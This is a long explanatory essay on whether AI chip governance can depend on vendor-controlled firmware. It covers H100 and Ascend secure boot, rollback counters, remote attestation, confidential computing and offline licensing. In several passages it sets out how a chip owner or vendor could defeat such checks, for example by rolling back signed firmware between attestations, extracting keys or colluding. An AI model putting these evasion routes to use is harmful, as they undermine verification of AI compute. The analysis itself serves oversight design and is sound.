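# Can AI Governance Rely on Chip Firmware That the Vendor Controls?

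## What is accelerator firmware, and who controls it?

Firmware is low-level code, stored on or loaded into a device, that starts and manages the device's hardware. Hard disks, phones and washing machines run it, and so do accelerators, which are processors for AI workloads. The main kind of accelerator in AI data centres is the graphics processing unit (GPU). The vendor, which designs the chip, normally writes its firmware too, and it holds the cryptographic keys that determine which firmware the chip will run. The owner, which possesses and operates the chip, can usually install or decline a new version but cannot write one that the chip will run.

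Control of firmware matters for AI governance because many proposals would have the chip itself report on its owner's computing, or stop working when the owner breaks a rule. These functions are called hardware-enabled mechanisms, though some would consist largely of firmware. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) sketched a scheme of operating licences that a vendor could send out as a firmware update, even to chips it has already sold. Anyone who relies on such a mechanism relies on code that the vendor controls and few outsiders can read.

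People often confuse firmware with hardware, drivers and applications. Hardware is the circuitry, which nobody can redesign once the chip is made. A driver is operating-system software that runs on the server's main processor (the CPU) and passes commands to the accelerator. Applications, such as a program that trains a language model, use the accelerator through the driver. Tasks can move between these layers over time. In recent NVIDIA GPUs, according to *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of NVIDIA's Linux driver manual, a small processor inside the GPU does set-up and management work that the driver used to do on the CPU. A skilled owner can rewrite a driver, but once a task has moved into signed firmware, only the vendor can change how the chip does it.

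### How a Hopper GPU starts

Hopper is the NVIDIA design behind the H100, a data-centre GPU. Besides its arithmetic units, the chip has several small control processors. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) checks the first firmware, and the GPU System Processor (GSP) then manages the chip's day-to-day operation. Another, SEC2, supports confidential computing, which uses hardware isolation and encryption meant to protect data in use from the machine's operator.

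NVIDIA has published overviews of all this but no full specification, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the start-up sequence together from outside. They added logging to the open parts of NVIDIA's driver, intercepted calls from the closed parts, and compared what they saw with the company's patents. Developers of an open Linux driver give a shorter account in the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. An NVIDIA engineer filled in the very beginning on the company's forum, in the thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* Between them they give this order of events:

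1. Power reaches the board. If the board carries a separate security chip (Microchip's CEC1736), that chip reads the FSP's firmware from flash memory and checks its signature.
2. The FSP starts from its boot ROM, which is code that the factory fixed in the silicon, and checks the same firmware a second time.
3. The server's operating system loads the NVIDIA driver. The driver takes two firmware files out of its own package, a small loader (GSP-FMC) and the much larger resource manager (GSP-RM), and puts them in ordinary, unprotected server memory.
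4. The driver sends the FSP a message with the loader's address in memory, a hash (a short fingerprint of the file), a public key and a signature.
5. The FSP copies the loader, verifies the signature and lets the loader run.
6. The loader sets aside GPU memory, copies the resource manager into it, verifies that file in turn, and starts the GSP on it.

Engineers call the hardware and first code that start such a chain the root of trust, because every later security check depends on them working correctly. An H100 board arguably has two candidates. The engineer on the forum considered the separate chip more fundamental because it starts first and controls all updates to the flash memory, while the Linux developers treat the FSP as the GPU's internal root. Either way, the driver only transfers files. An owner can tamper with the driver or with the memory that holds the files, but the signature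 check should detect an altered file.

The accounts differ in places. Gu and colleagues expand FMC as "First Mutable Code", while the Linux developers expand it as "Falcon Microcontroller". NVIDIA staff said in a conference talk that the FSP switches on confidential computing and produces the chip's signed reports about itself, but NVIDIA's patents assign both tasks to SEC2. Gu and colleagues think this difference doesn't affect security, because the user has to trust both processors anyway. That is right for a cloud customer who has already decided to trust NVIDIA, but a government still deciding whether to trust these processors would presumably want to know which one does what.

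### Signatures, fuses and old versions

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. NVIDIA signs a firmware file with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from the holder of the private key and has not changed since. Secure boot is a start-up process that runs only code with a valid signature from an accepted key. In step 4 above, the driver supplies a public key along with the signature. This alone would prove nothing, because anybody can generate a pair of keys and sign a file. The chip must therefore hold some fixed reference that identifies NVIDIA's keys.

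Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in the company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, conclude that with secure boot the GPU will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware. They also mention hardware that prevents changes to the firmware after it loads, until the next reset. A signature identifies who approved a file, but it doesn't show whether the file contains bugs or undisclosed functions. Petrie points to two ways around the check without tampering with the chip. Someone could steal the private signing key, or a vendor employee could insert a backdoor, a deliberately hidden function that gives someone access or control the owner has not agreed to.

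Chips store permanent data in fuses, microscopic links that a manufacturer can burn once and nobody can restore. Each H100 has its own private identity key in fuses, according to an NVIDIA blog post on the chip's confidential computing. The chip can use this key to prove its identity and to sign a statement of which code it has loaded (remote attestation, the subject of the next section). NVIDIA signs firmware with a different key, which it keeps to itself, and code signed with that key can run on a great many chips.

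Vendors also need ways to withdraw approval. Key revocation makes a chip stop accepting a particular signing key, for instance one that has leaked. Signatures do not expire by themselves, so older firmware with known vulnerabilities still has a valid one. Rollback protection stops a chip from running that older firmware by using a version counter that only rises. Petrie quotes NVIDIA's H100 product brief, which lists code authentication, key revocation and rollback protection as functions of the separate security chip.

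Suppose the counter in a chip stands at 5. The chip will refuse to start version 4, even with a valid signature, because 4 is below 5, but it will start version 5. Then someone finds a serious flaw in version 5, and the vendor signs a repaired version 6. The owner can install version 6, but can still go back to the flawed version 5 until someone raises the counter to 6. On a chip that never receives the update, the counter stays at 5 and the flaw stays usable for as long as the chip lasts. Petrie makes the same point about his licensing scheme, and wants proof from each chip that its counter has gone up.

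A cloud company protecting its customers can solve this problem by patching promptly. The problem is worse for a rule aimed at the chip's owner, because the owner decides whether to patch.

A vendor has reason to hesitate before raising the counter, because nobody can lower it again. If version 6 turns out to crash servers, the owner cannot go back to an earlier version. Downgrades are common enough that NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* has a chapter on forcing one. For eight-GPU Hopper boards used for confidential computing, NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists a downgrade from firmware 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier as "not supported". That could mean that the hardware blocks the older version, or only that NVIDIA will not help a customer who runs it.

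Control of the counter can also be shared. NVIDIA's documentation for its automotive chips describes two sets of fuses whose values are added together. NVIDIA burns one set on its own production line, and software cannot change it. NVIDIA leaves the other set to the company that builds the chip into a product. The H100 may work differently.

### Which parts outsiders can read

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, with every release. According to NVIDIA's driver notes, confidential computing and all GPUs from the Blackwell generation (the one after Hopper) onward work only with these open modules. However, the modules depend on the GSP, whose code NVIDIA ships as binary files that people can read only with great effort. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*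 reproduces a note in which NVIDIA describes its resource manager as split between the CPU and the GSP.

Hector Martin, a developer of Asahi Linux, objected that NVIDIA had moved most of its kernel driver into firmware before opening the rest, as PC Gamer reported in *Nvidia's moved most of the code to firmware*. NVIDIA says it moved the code for performance, because code on the GSP, a processor on the GPU, can access the GPU's internals faster than code on the CPU. Whatever the motive, the published code does not include the firmware that runs on the GSP.

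The open modules still let Gu and colleagues watch the traffic between the driver and the GSP and decode 1,588 types of command, though not follow what the GSP did with them. They also read the whole window of control registers that an H100 exposes to its host server, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential computing switched on, nearly all of the reads returned zeros, as they should behind a firewall. But 1,042 locations still returned values, and the researchers could not tell whether those locations were harmless because NVIDIA keeps its register specifications private. They asked the company to explain them. They had to mark the security of data that travels through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, as unknown because the CUDA libraries on the CPU are also closed.

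In the forum thread *About CE and SEC2*, a developer asked NVIDIA how SEC2 and the chip's copy engines work together. NVIDIA replied, "we do not document these further", but offered to consider specific requests.

### Who can install an update, and who can refuse one

Firmware reaches a Hopper GPU by two routes. The driver includes the GSP's firmware and loads it each time it starts the GPU, so whoever installs the driver also chooses the GSP version, within the limits set by signatures and version checks. Other firmware is stored in flash memory on the board. It changes only when the operator deliberately updates it, usually through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer in the server that administrators use to configure and restart the machine over a network.

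To update the firmware, the operator runs a command with the address, user name and password of the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), according to NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps*. One package covers the GPU's start-up code, the switches that link the GPUs, the external security chips and other parts. The new code takes effect only after a reset or power cycle, according to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, and for the external security chips a technician has to cut the mains power to the whole server.

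An owner can refuse an update by not installing it, and NVIDIA's documented procedure gives the company no way to push firmware into somebody else's data centre. But the vendor decides which updates are available, because the owner cannot install a change the vendor has not signed. A new governance function in firmware therefore requires the vendor to write and sign it and the owner to load it. Petrie suggests some ways to press a reluctant owner, such as a legal duty to update, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips. When a company rents its computing from a cloud provider, the provider decides whether to install an update, and the tenant can at most check the result.

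The BMC is itself a possible security risk. NVIDIA notes that an administrator can turn a GPU's confidential-computing mode on and off through the BMC or from the host. Gu and colleagues therefore count the BMC among the tools of a hostile operator, who might also use it to load different firmware. The signature checks should still stop code that NVIDIA never signed, but they won't stop an old signed version that the counter permits.

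Other components in the rack also have firmware. For one system built around its GB200 chips, NVIDIA lists separate firmware files for two kinds of management controller, BlueField-3 and ConnectX-7 network cards, network switches and power supplies. A BlueField card has its own management controller and root of trust. The H100 version of such a system can also contain an Intel network card, which adds a second company's code. Firmware in the networking equipment matters for any rule about how many chips may work together on one training run, because much of the traffic between servers passes through network cards and switches, and a GPU cannot independently detect what lies beyond them.

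Adding devices does not necessarily add independent sources of evidence. NVIDIA (2026) states in its device attestation documentation that the certificates of its external roots of trust all lead back to an NVIDIA root certificate and that it supports no alternatives. NVIDIA therefore vouches for the security chip even when another company, such as Microchip, makes it.

### The same arrangement at Huawei

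Huawei, the Chinese company whose Ascend accelerators compete with NVIDIA's, holds its keys in much the same way. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) gives an insider's account of the Ascend 910A, as most of the work was done at Huawei's research centre in Zurich. Huawei embeds a root key in the chip's fuses during manufacture. When the chip powers on, a control CPU boots a minimal Linux system, checks that the firmware image carries the manufacturer's signature, and then sets up the task scheduler, the memory manager and the AI cores. The signature check should prevent an operator from loading unsigned firmware.

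The paper mainly describes a research prototype that adds confidential computing to the 910A by modifying its firmware, with no new hardware. The prototype reveals little about what Huawei ships to customers, but it shows how much a vendor can change in a finished chip through firmware alone. It encrypts models and data, cuts the host server off from the chip's memory while a model runs, and disables debugging commands. Dhar and colleagues treat the cloud provider and all its software as hostile, but they assume that the chip and the company that signed its code can be trusted.

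An American inspector checking a cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips would thus face the same problem as a Chinese inspector checking Nvidia's H100s, because each would have to trust a vendor from the other country.

### What governance asks of a chip

In a verification scheme, the verifier checks the computing done by the prover, usually the chip's owner. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted proposals for hardware governance into twenty mechanisms for monitoring (finding out what the chips are doing), verification (confirming what the owner claims about them) or enforcement (preventing or punishing a breach). The paper rated the feasibility of each mechanism from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

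| Function | Ready or partly ready | Still needs research, or speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Cloud billing records; coarse power monitoring | Counting operations on the chip |
| Verification | Physical inspection of data centres | Attested workloads; proof of how a model was trained |
| Enforcement | Export controls; cloud providers refusing customers | Off-switches in the chip; remote disablement |

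The mechanisms in the middle column, which is only a partial list, depend very little on firmware. A power meter or an on-site inspection works the same whatever code the GPU runs. The mechanisms in the right-hand column require the chip to produce evidence or carry out commands, and Ansari observes that treaties would rely most on these, the least mature mechanisms. Some designs avoid the vendor's ordinary firmware by putting the checks in dedicated circuits or in a separate processor with published code. The cheapest way to count operations, however, reuses performance counters that the H100 already has. Ansari considers this method the weakest against a determined cheat, because engineers built those counters for debugging and firmware interfaces can access them.

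His ratings come from published literature, not from tests, and some of that literature is out of date. For example, he reports that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support several GPUs working together, but Nertney and Mandakolathur had already described multi-GPU modes for Hopper and Blackwell in August 2025. The broad pattern of his ratings probably still holds.

How well firmware can do any of these jobs depends on who might want it to misbehave. The most obvious candidate is the chip's owner, who has physical possession, administrator rights and perhaps a strong wish to train a model that the rules forbid. Secure boot and rollback protection exist largely to resist the owner, but their makers had in mind a cloud company that might spy on its tenants. Gu and colleagues note that the tenant's protected virtual machine keeps full privileges to configure the GPU. An AI developer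 that runs its own data centre would be both owner and tenant, and so would have those privileges too. NVIDIA's threat model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside, which a well-funded state might attempt.

An outside attacker, such as a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, owns neither the chips nor the signing keys and has to break in. This attacker may want to steal a model or make an honest owner appear to be cheating. The owner and the vendor both want to keep this attacker out, and installing firmware updates promptly helps.

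The vendor can sign any firmware, including firmware that contains a mistake, conceals an embarrassing flaw, or includes a function that favours the vendor's customers or interests. None of the checks described so far would prevent this, because they all rely on a key that the vendor holds.

The vendor's government has no signing key, but it may be able to secretly compel the company that does. It could demand a hidden function in the firmware, or have the vendor withhold the updates and licences that chips abroad depend on. Ansari expects many states to find remote disablement unacceptable because it would give a single authority leverage over everyone else's computing. This may not threaten a domestic regulator in the vendor's home country, but in a treaty between rivals, each side would have to assume that the other might use its vendors this way.

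## What does remote attestation prove about firmware?

An H100 only starts firmware that NVIDIA has signed, but this check, called secure boot, happens inside the chip, where nobody outside the data centre can observe it. Remote attestation gives outsiders some evidence. The chip sends a signed report of which code it has loaded, and a remote verifier can check the signature. The report also identifies the firmware version, which secure boot doesn't reveal.

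### One exchange, step by step

The verifier begins by sending the chip a nonce, a large random number that it will use only once. The chip answers with a report. In simplified form:

`Sign_sk(H(firmware) || version || nonce)`

- `H` is the hash function that produces the firmware's fingerprint. In practice nobody can construct a second file with the same one.
- `version` is the firmware's version number.
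- `nonce` is the number the verifier has just sent. Without it, an owner could record a report on a day when the chip ran approved firmware and replay it for years.
- `||` joins the three items into one message.
- `sk` is a secret key that only the chip should hold, and `Sign_sk` produces a signature with it. The chip sends the message along with the signature.

Gu and colleagues captured the attestation exchange on an H100 and found that the report held 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The chip signs the records with an attestation key, which it derives from a secret in its fuses and measurements of its early firmware. It uses a separate identity key, also in the fuses, to sign a certificate for the attestation key. If the measured early firmware changes, the attestation key changes too.

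The verifier then works through these checks:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. They lead from the attestation key, through the individual chip, a provisioning certificate and the chip model, up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier discards the root certificate that the driver supplied and uses its own copy, because someone may have tampered with the driver.
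2. It asks NVIDIA's certificate status service whether the company has revoked any of them. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a list of what a verification result contains, this query carries a nonce too, so an old "good" answer won't pass as a new one.
3. It checks the report's signature and looks for its own nonce.
4. It reads which driver and which VBIOS (the graphics card's start-up firmware) the report names, downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, and checks NVIDIA's signature on them.
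5. It compares the hashes. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

NVIDIA designed its attestation for cloud customers, whose own virtual machines run the checks. In a governance scheme, the verifier would be outside the chip owner's system, and the nonce and the report would have to pass through the owner's equipment. The owner could drop or delay them but could not change the report without invalidating its signature, and the verifier could treat a persistent lack of response as a violation.

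Outsiders can't always tell what the hashes mean. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer went through much the same steps and still had to ask what the driver values cover. The driver package includes both the GSP's firmware and code for the CPU, so a verifier would want to know exactly what was measured.

### What the verifier has to take from the vendor

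NVIDIA signs the firmware, certifies the chip's identity key, publishes the reference values and answers queries about revoked certificates. Its cloud service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, can also compare a GPU's evidence with the reference values and issue a signed token that other software can accept. Each of these roles can fail if NVIDIA acts dishonestly, whether by choice or on its government's orders, or if an attacker breaks into its systems.

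| Vendor's role | If the vendor is dishonest | If an outsider takes over the role |
|---|---|---|
| Signing firmware | Firmware with a hidden function passes every check | The chip runs the attacker's firmware, though its hash should be missing from the reference values |
| Certifying device keys | A key with no chip behind it gets a certificate, and ordinary software can then imitate an approved GPU | The same, until NVIDIA notices and revokes the certificate |
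| Publishing reference values | A special build joins the approved list, or an honest build disappears from it | The same with a stolen signing key; without the key, a break-in can only block or delay the values |
| Reporting revocations | A leaked key stays valid, or an honest owner's chips start to fail | The same, if the attacker can also sign the answers |
| Running the checking service | The service passes or fails a chip whatever the evidence | The same |

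Unlike secure boot, attestation therefore offers some protection against a stolen firmware-signing key, but only if the hashes come from code that the thief has not replaced. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that firmware in effect attests to itself, so malicious firmware might conceal its own presence. They propose taking sample chips apart and scanning the memory that stores the firmware, ideally only the part with the first start-up code. They still expect ordinary attestation to catch less sophisticated tampering.

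NVIDIA's checking service is the easiest of its five roles for a verifier to do without. Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, can check a GPU's evidence with a locally deployed verifier instead of sending it to NVIDIA's cloud service. Intel notes that this local verifier still gets all its reference values and certificate statuses from NVIDIA, so using it removes only one of the five roles.

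The reference values are at least public. A wiki page of the IETF, which sets internet standards, gives the address of NVIDIA's service and a sample of its entries, which cover GPU drivers, VBIOS versions, network cards and switches. Someone who archived the list could spot an odd addition, unless the service gave different users different answers. Public logs of firmware, discussed later, try to prevent that. NVIDIA also collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU, according to the service's privacy notice. If a Chinese inspectorate used the service to check H100s, an American company would learn which chips it had checked, and I suspect few governments would accept that.

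Baker and colleagues also consider what to do when the verifier distrusts the vendor's reference values. The verifier and the prover could produce their own by jointly emulating a compliant start-up inside a confidential computing environment that neither can secretly manipulate. That would show which hash belongs to which firmware file, but nothing new about what the file does. Both parties would also still need a reason to trust the environment.

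### Four conclusions from one report

If an attestation report passes every check, a verifier might want to conclude that the code is authentic, that it is harmless, that it has stayed loaded since the last check, and that the chip has done only the work its owner declared. The evidence is much stronger for some of these conclusions than for others.

Attestation is good evidence that firmware is authentic, at least when the concern is tampering by the chip's owner. A matching hash means that the chip loaded the same file that NVIDIA listed, as long as the trusted computing base (all the hardware and code on which the claim depends) works. This offers little protection against the vendor, because an authentic file is one that the vendor has approved.

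Matching hashes in an attestation report show that two files are identical, but both could contain the same bug or backdoor, so the report is no evidence that the code is harmless. To judge what the firmware does, someone has to read its source code and confirm with a reproducible build that this source produces the file with that hash. Outsiders can't do this for the GSP's firmware because it is closed-source.

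Proving that the code stayed loaded is harder. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Hopper and Blackwell hardware prevents changes to firmware between loading and the next reset, so a report may cover the whole period since the chip last started. But the owner decides when to reset the chip, and could pass a check on Monday, restart with an older signed version that lacks some governance function, train a forbidden model, then restore the approved version on Friday and pass again. The simplified report above has no field for the time of the last start or the number of resets.

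The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration, not the model, the training data or the program, so it can't confirm that the GPU is doing the declared work. A CPU with confidential computing can add a signed measurement of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch, which narrows down what the work could be. But a general-purpose training program will run with whatever model and data the user supplies, and the measurement of that program doesn't identify them.

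Baker and colleagues propose to close this gap with workload certificates. Trusted system software on the chips would record which code, data and models the chips processed, and sign the record. A limited version already exists as open-source software. In the full design, the owner labels the parts of memory that hold model weights and data, and the system software tests whether the labels are true. But a dishonest owner could disguise a forbidden model's weights as innocent output. Baker and colleagues list testing the labels as an open research problem, even assuming the system software is trustworthy.

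### How to show that firmware stayed in place

A chip's log of its own work is useful only if the logging code runs all the time. Baker and colleagues list several ways to prove that it does, most of them only in outline.

The owners of many devices can now switch secure boot off. The vendor could issue an update that stops anyone from doing so, but vendors have tried this on other products and left exploitable flaws. The update would also have to block signed firmware versions that lack the logging function, or the owner could go back to one of them.

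A hardware counter would record lapses but not prevent them. It would go up with every clock cycle in which the chip ran without the appropriate firmware, and never go down. The verifier would read it at the next inspection. This seems the neatest solution, but the circuitry has to be designed into the chip, so it probably wouldn't help with the millions of accelerators already in use.

The verifier could also send attestation requests at random times and demand quick answers. If requests arrive at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that none arrives during a firmware swap lasting t hours is e^(−λt). At an average of one request an hour, an owner who swaps the firmware for three hours has about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding detection, and one who swaps it for a whole day has almost no chance. The deadline must be shorter than a chip's restart time, or the owner could wait for a request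 and then put the approved firmware back before answering. Baker and colleagues warn that such requests may be incompatible with an air gap, which keeps a sensitive cluster off outside networks.

Memory that loses its contents in a restart could also provide evidence that the chip has not restarted. The verifier could send the chip an encrypted password at start-up and ask for it back weeks later, or the system software could keep track of how long it has been running. Hopper has some of the necessary features, since SEC2 can trigger a reset that deletes session keys and wipes protected memory. The password method fails if the owner can copy the password out and reload it after a restart, so it depends on the chip's memory protection as well as its firmware.

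Comparing the chip-hours on the workload certificates with the hours the chips ran would expose missing records. Suppose an owner says that 10,000 chips ran continuously for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If the certificates add up to only 6.8 million, the owner has to explain the other 400,000. The verifier must learn the number of chips from another source, and if the owner claims that chips were idle, the verifier needs a different check, such as an electricity meter. A meter works independently of the firmware, but it measures only whether the chips were busy, not which code they ran. Baker and colleagues also suggest a tamper-resistant count of the certificates each chip has issued, and licences that a chip must renew to keep working normally, which the next section covers.

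Most of these methods guard against a dishonest owner but assume an honest vendor. If the two collude, as a state might arrange between a domestic chip company and AI laboratory, the vendor can supply firmware that returns the right password and reports an unbroken running time, though the electricity meter would still work.

### Confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell

Attestation on these GPUs mainly serves confidential computing, which also requires a CPU with a matching feature, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The CPU encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the server's operator can't read it. The driver inside that machine then agrees on a shared secret with the GPU, and the two derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys on an H100. Data passes between the CPU and GPU through a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that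 both can access, and should be encrypted or signed while it is there. The GPU decrypts the data into a protected region of its own memory, which a firewall prevents the host from accessing.

In AI governance, this could let a verifier test a developer's model without seeing the model or revealing the tests. A signature would show that the agreed program produced the result. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations of this kind with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

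Gu and colleagues found gaps in this protection when they examined six data paths on the H100. The contents of the driver's commands to the GSP were encrypted, but most of the accompanying metadata was not. A hostile operator could learn something about the GPU's activity from the unencrypted metadata and might be able to disrupt the sequence of commands. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata too.

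Support for confidential computing across several GPUs arrived in stages. For Hopper, NVIDIA added a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns eight GPUs and four switches to one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes listed the B200, a Blackwell GPU, for single-GPU use (NVIDIA, 2025). By June 2026, eight B200s were working together with encrypted links between them (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). For Rubin, the next generation, NVIDIA promises the same protection across a whole rack at close to normal speed on its *Confidential AI Solutions* page.

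Among these sources, Asad and Grunseid give the most detailed measurements of confidential computing's overhead on Blackwell. They used one server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200s, and ran each workload twice on the same disks and GPUs, once with confidential computing on the CPU and GPU and once without. SGLang, in the table, is a program for serving language models.

| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
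|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on one GPU, standard SGLang | 34–39% less output |
| Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU, modified SGLang | Mostly about 1% or less; 6.5% in the worst case |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs | About 1.5% less output |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs | About 3% less output |
| The same, with short answers of 256 tokens | 14% less output |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit dense model | 13% more time per step |
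| Training on eight GPUs, mixture-of-experts model | 11% more time per step |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit dense model | 24% more time per step |

The high figure for standard SGLang comes from software that waits for encrypted transfers when it could be computing. Each command that the CPU sends to the GPU also has a fixed delay of about 12 microseconds. In one test with a different serving program, a single step of text generation used about 185 commands, and the delays added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. The overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid, and it slows training most, because the chips exchange data constantly. NVIDIA also reports minimal overhead in its own test of Qwen 3.5 on SGLang.

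Asad and Grunseid published from Confidential.ai, a company that presumably has an interest in low overhead figures, though they report the unflattering ones too. Their summary gives 10 to 13 per cent for training but omits the 24 per cent result. They assumed the system was secure, did not time attestation itself, and ran their tests within one server. In confidential mode on this system, a network card can't read GPU memory directly, so traffic between servers takes a slower route through the CPU. The training runs that a treaty would probably cover use thousands of chips in many servers, and these measurements can't show how much overhead confidential mode would add there.

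Confidential mode also restricts the tools engineers use to time and profile a GPU's work, because their readings could leak secrets. For a regulator, counting operations with the chip's performance counters may therefore conflict with keeping the owner's data confidential.

### Physical attacks and the vendors' threat models

Physical attacks have undermined attestation on processors already in commercial use. If an owner extracts a chip's attestation key, software can use it to sign false reports that appear to come from that chip. Revoking the key helps only after somebody notices that it has been compromised.

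NVIDIA's threat model builds on those of Intel TDX and AMD SEV. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the attacker may control the host's operating system, intercept traffic between CPU and GPU, install different firmware or pull the GPU out of the server. The model excludes denial of service, since whoever runs a server can always switch it off. It also excludes attacks inside the chip package, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That gives some reassurance to a cloud customer with data on one particular GPU, but an owner with thousands of GPUs can afford to ruin a few.

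The vendors do address some physical threats. NVIDIA lists countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker deliberately causes hardware errors, among the features it added before Hopper. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encrypting the link between CPU and GPU as a safeguard against physical attacks on it. Vendors usually issue a firmware update for flaws that researchers find later. There are many such flaws, and Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

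An update can't repair a flaw in the circuitry or the boot ROM. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If the chips aren't replaced, they suggest watching the hardware with tamper-evident cameras and inspecting a random sample of chips.

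## Could firmware make a chip stop without a licence?

Remote attestation lets a verifier check which firmware a chip has loaded, but the chip keeps working whatever the verifier concludes. Under a scheme called offline licensing, the chip would stop by itself unless its owner kept supplying it with licences, which are small files that a regulator signs. The regulator could shut the chip down by issuing no more licences. A licence can reach the chip by any route, even email, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

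Two reports from January 2024, one from RAND, outlined the idea. Petrie's 2024 paper then worked out a deliberately minimal version. He wanted to help enforce the US export controls on advanced AI chips, inconvenience approved owners as little as possible, and have something ready within a year, so he put the mechanism in firmware.

### The licence and the meter

Each licence in Petrie's design has three fields, and the regulator signs the whole file with its private key:

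- an allowance, which is the number of clock cycles the chip may run (10^15 in his example)
- a device ID, which names the one chip that may use the licence
- a licence ID, which must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before

After secure boot, the firmware goes through these steps:

1. It looks in the chip's permanent memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the device ID matches, that the licence ID is new, that the allowance makes sense (a negative number would not) and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. This public key is part of the firmware file.
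3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute anything.
4. If one passes, the firmware permanently records its ID and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter falls with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 1.

Clock cycles measure how long a chip has run, not how much useful work it has done. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and because he wanted only to switch chips on or off. An owner can use a licence measured in clock cycles either to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an old one, so the regulator has to judge the owner's purpose from the licence application.

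The permanent record in step 4 prevents an owner from using one licence forever. Ordinary flash memory is too easy to rewrite, and signing the record does not help if the owner can restore an earlier copy. Petrie's preferred solution is to burn a fuse for each licence, as chips already do for rollback protection. However, a finished chip may have few fuses to spare, and Petrie guesses that "10s or 100s" of bits are unused.

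### How long 100 fuses last

A chip running continuously at 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, would use up Petrie's example licence in about a week:

`10^15 cycles ÷ (1.7 × 10^9 cycles per second) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days`

If the chip has 100 spare fuse bits and each licence uses one, it can accept licences for 681 days, or about 1.9 years. After that it can never accept another, even if the regulator approves of the owner. For the chip to stay usable for five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days (roughly 2.7 × 10^15 cycles). With 10 spare bits, each would have to last six months.

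The longer a licence lasts, the longer a chip can keep running after a regulator decides to stop it. Suppose a chip accepts an 18-day licence in the morning and the regulator learns that afternoon that smugglers have taken the chip. It will run for another 18 days, or 72 if the smugglers also have three unused 18-day licences for it. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, regulators could require an owner to prove by remote attestation that it has used its old ones.

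Another problem is that the chip loses the meter's reading, and whatever remained of the licence, whenever it loses power, because it has nowhere safe to store a number that keeps changing. A chip that powers down once a week therefore burns a fuse every week, however long its licences last, and uses up 100 fuses in less than two years. Some firmware updates only take effect after a power cycle, so installing them would also shorten the chip's life.

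Petrie also describes a version that needs no permanent record. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a random number, and the regulator signs a reply that works only for that request. This avoids using fuses, but no chip can start until the regulator replies.

### What the H100 was thought to have

Petrie rated two hardware features as essential: firmware verification with rollback protection, and permanent memory that an attacker can't easily modify. The memory isn't essential if the chip requests a new licence at every start. He rated three more features as moderately important: attestation that covers the version counter and the use of licences, several meters that can be compared with each other, and some way to detect or resist physical tampering.

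Petrie infers from NVIDIA's public product brief that the H100 has the essential features. The brief lists rollback protection among the functions of the board's separate security chip. The version counter used for rollback protection needs protected memory, so an H100 board presumably has some, though Petrie acknowledges that nobody outside NVIDIA can tell how much of it is free. The memory may also be in the security chip rather than the GPU, where the licensing code would presumably run. NVIDIA would know whether the GPU's firmware could write to that memory, but outsiders can't tell from the brief.

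The paper's 2024 timetable is now out of date. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and thought that licensing could reach both new and existing chips within twelve months. He reasoned that licensing was probably simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA added to some gaming cards in 2021, because the firmware would not have to recognise what kind of work the chip was doing. rebuilding.tech's policy proposal, *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, is more cautious. It lists offline licensing as a possible mechanism but warns that some of the mechanisms it lists may need years of research before anyone can implement them securely.

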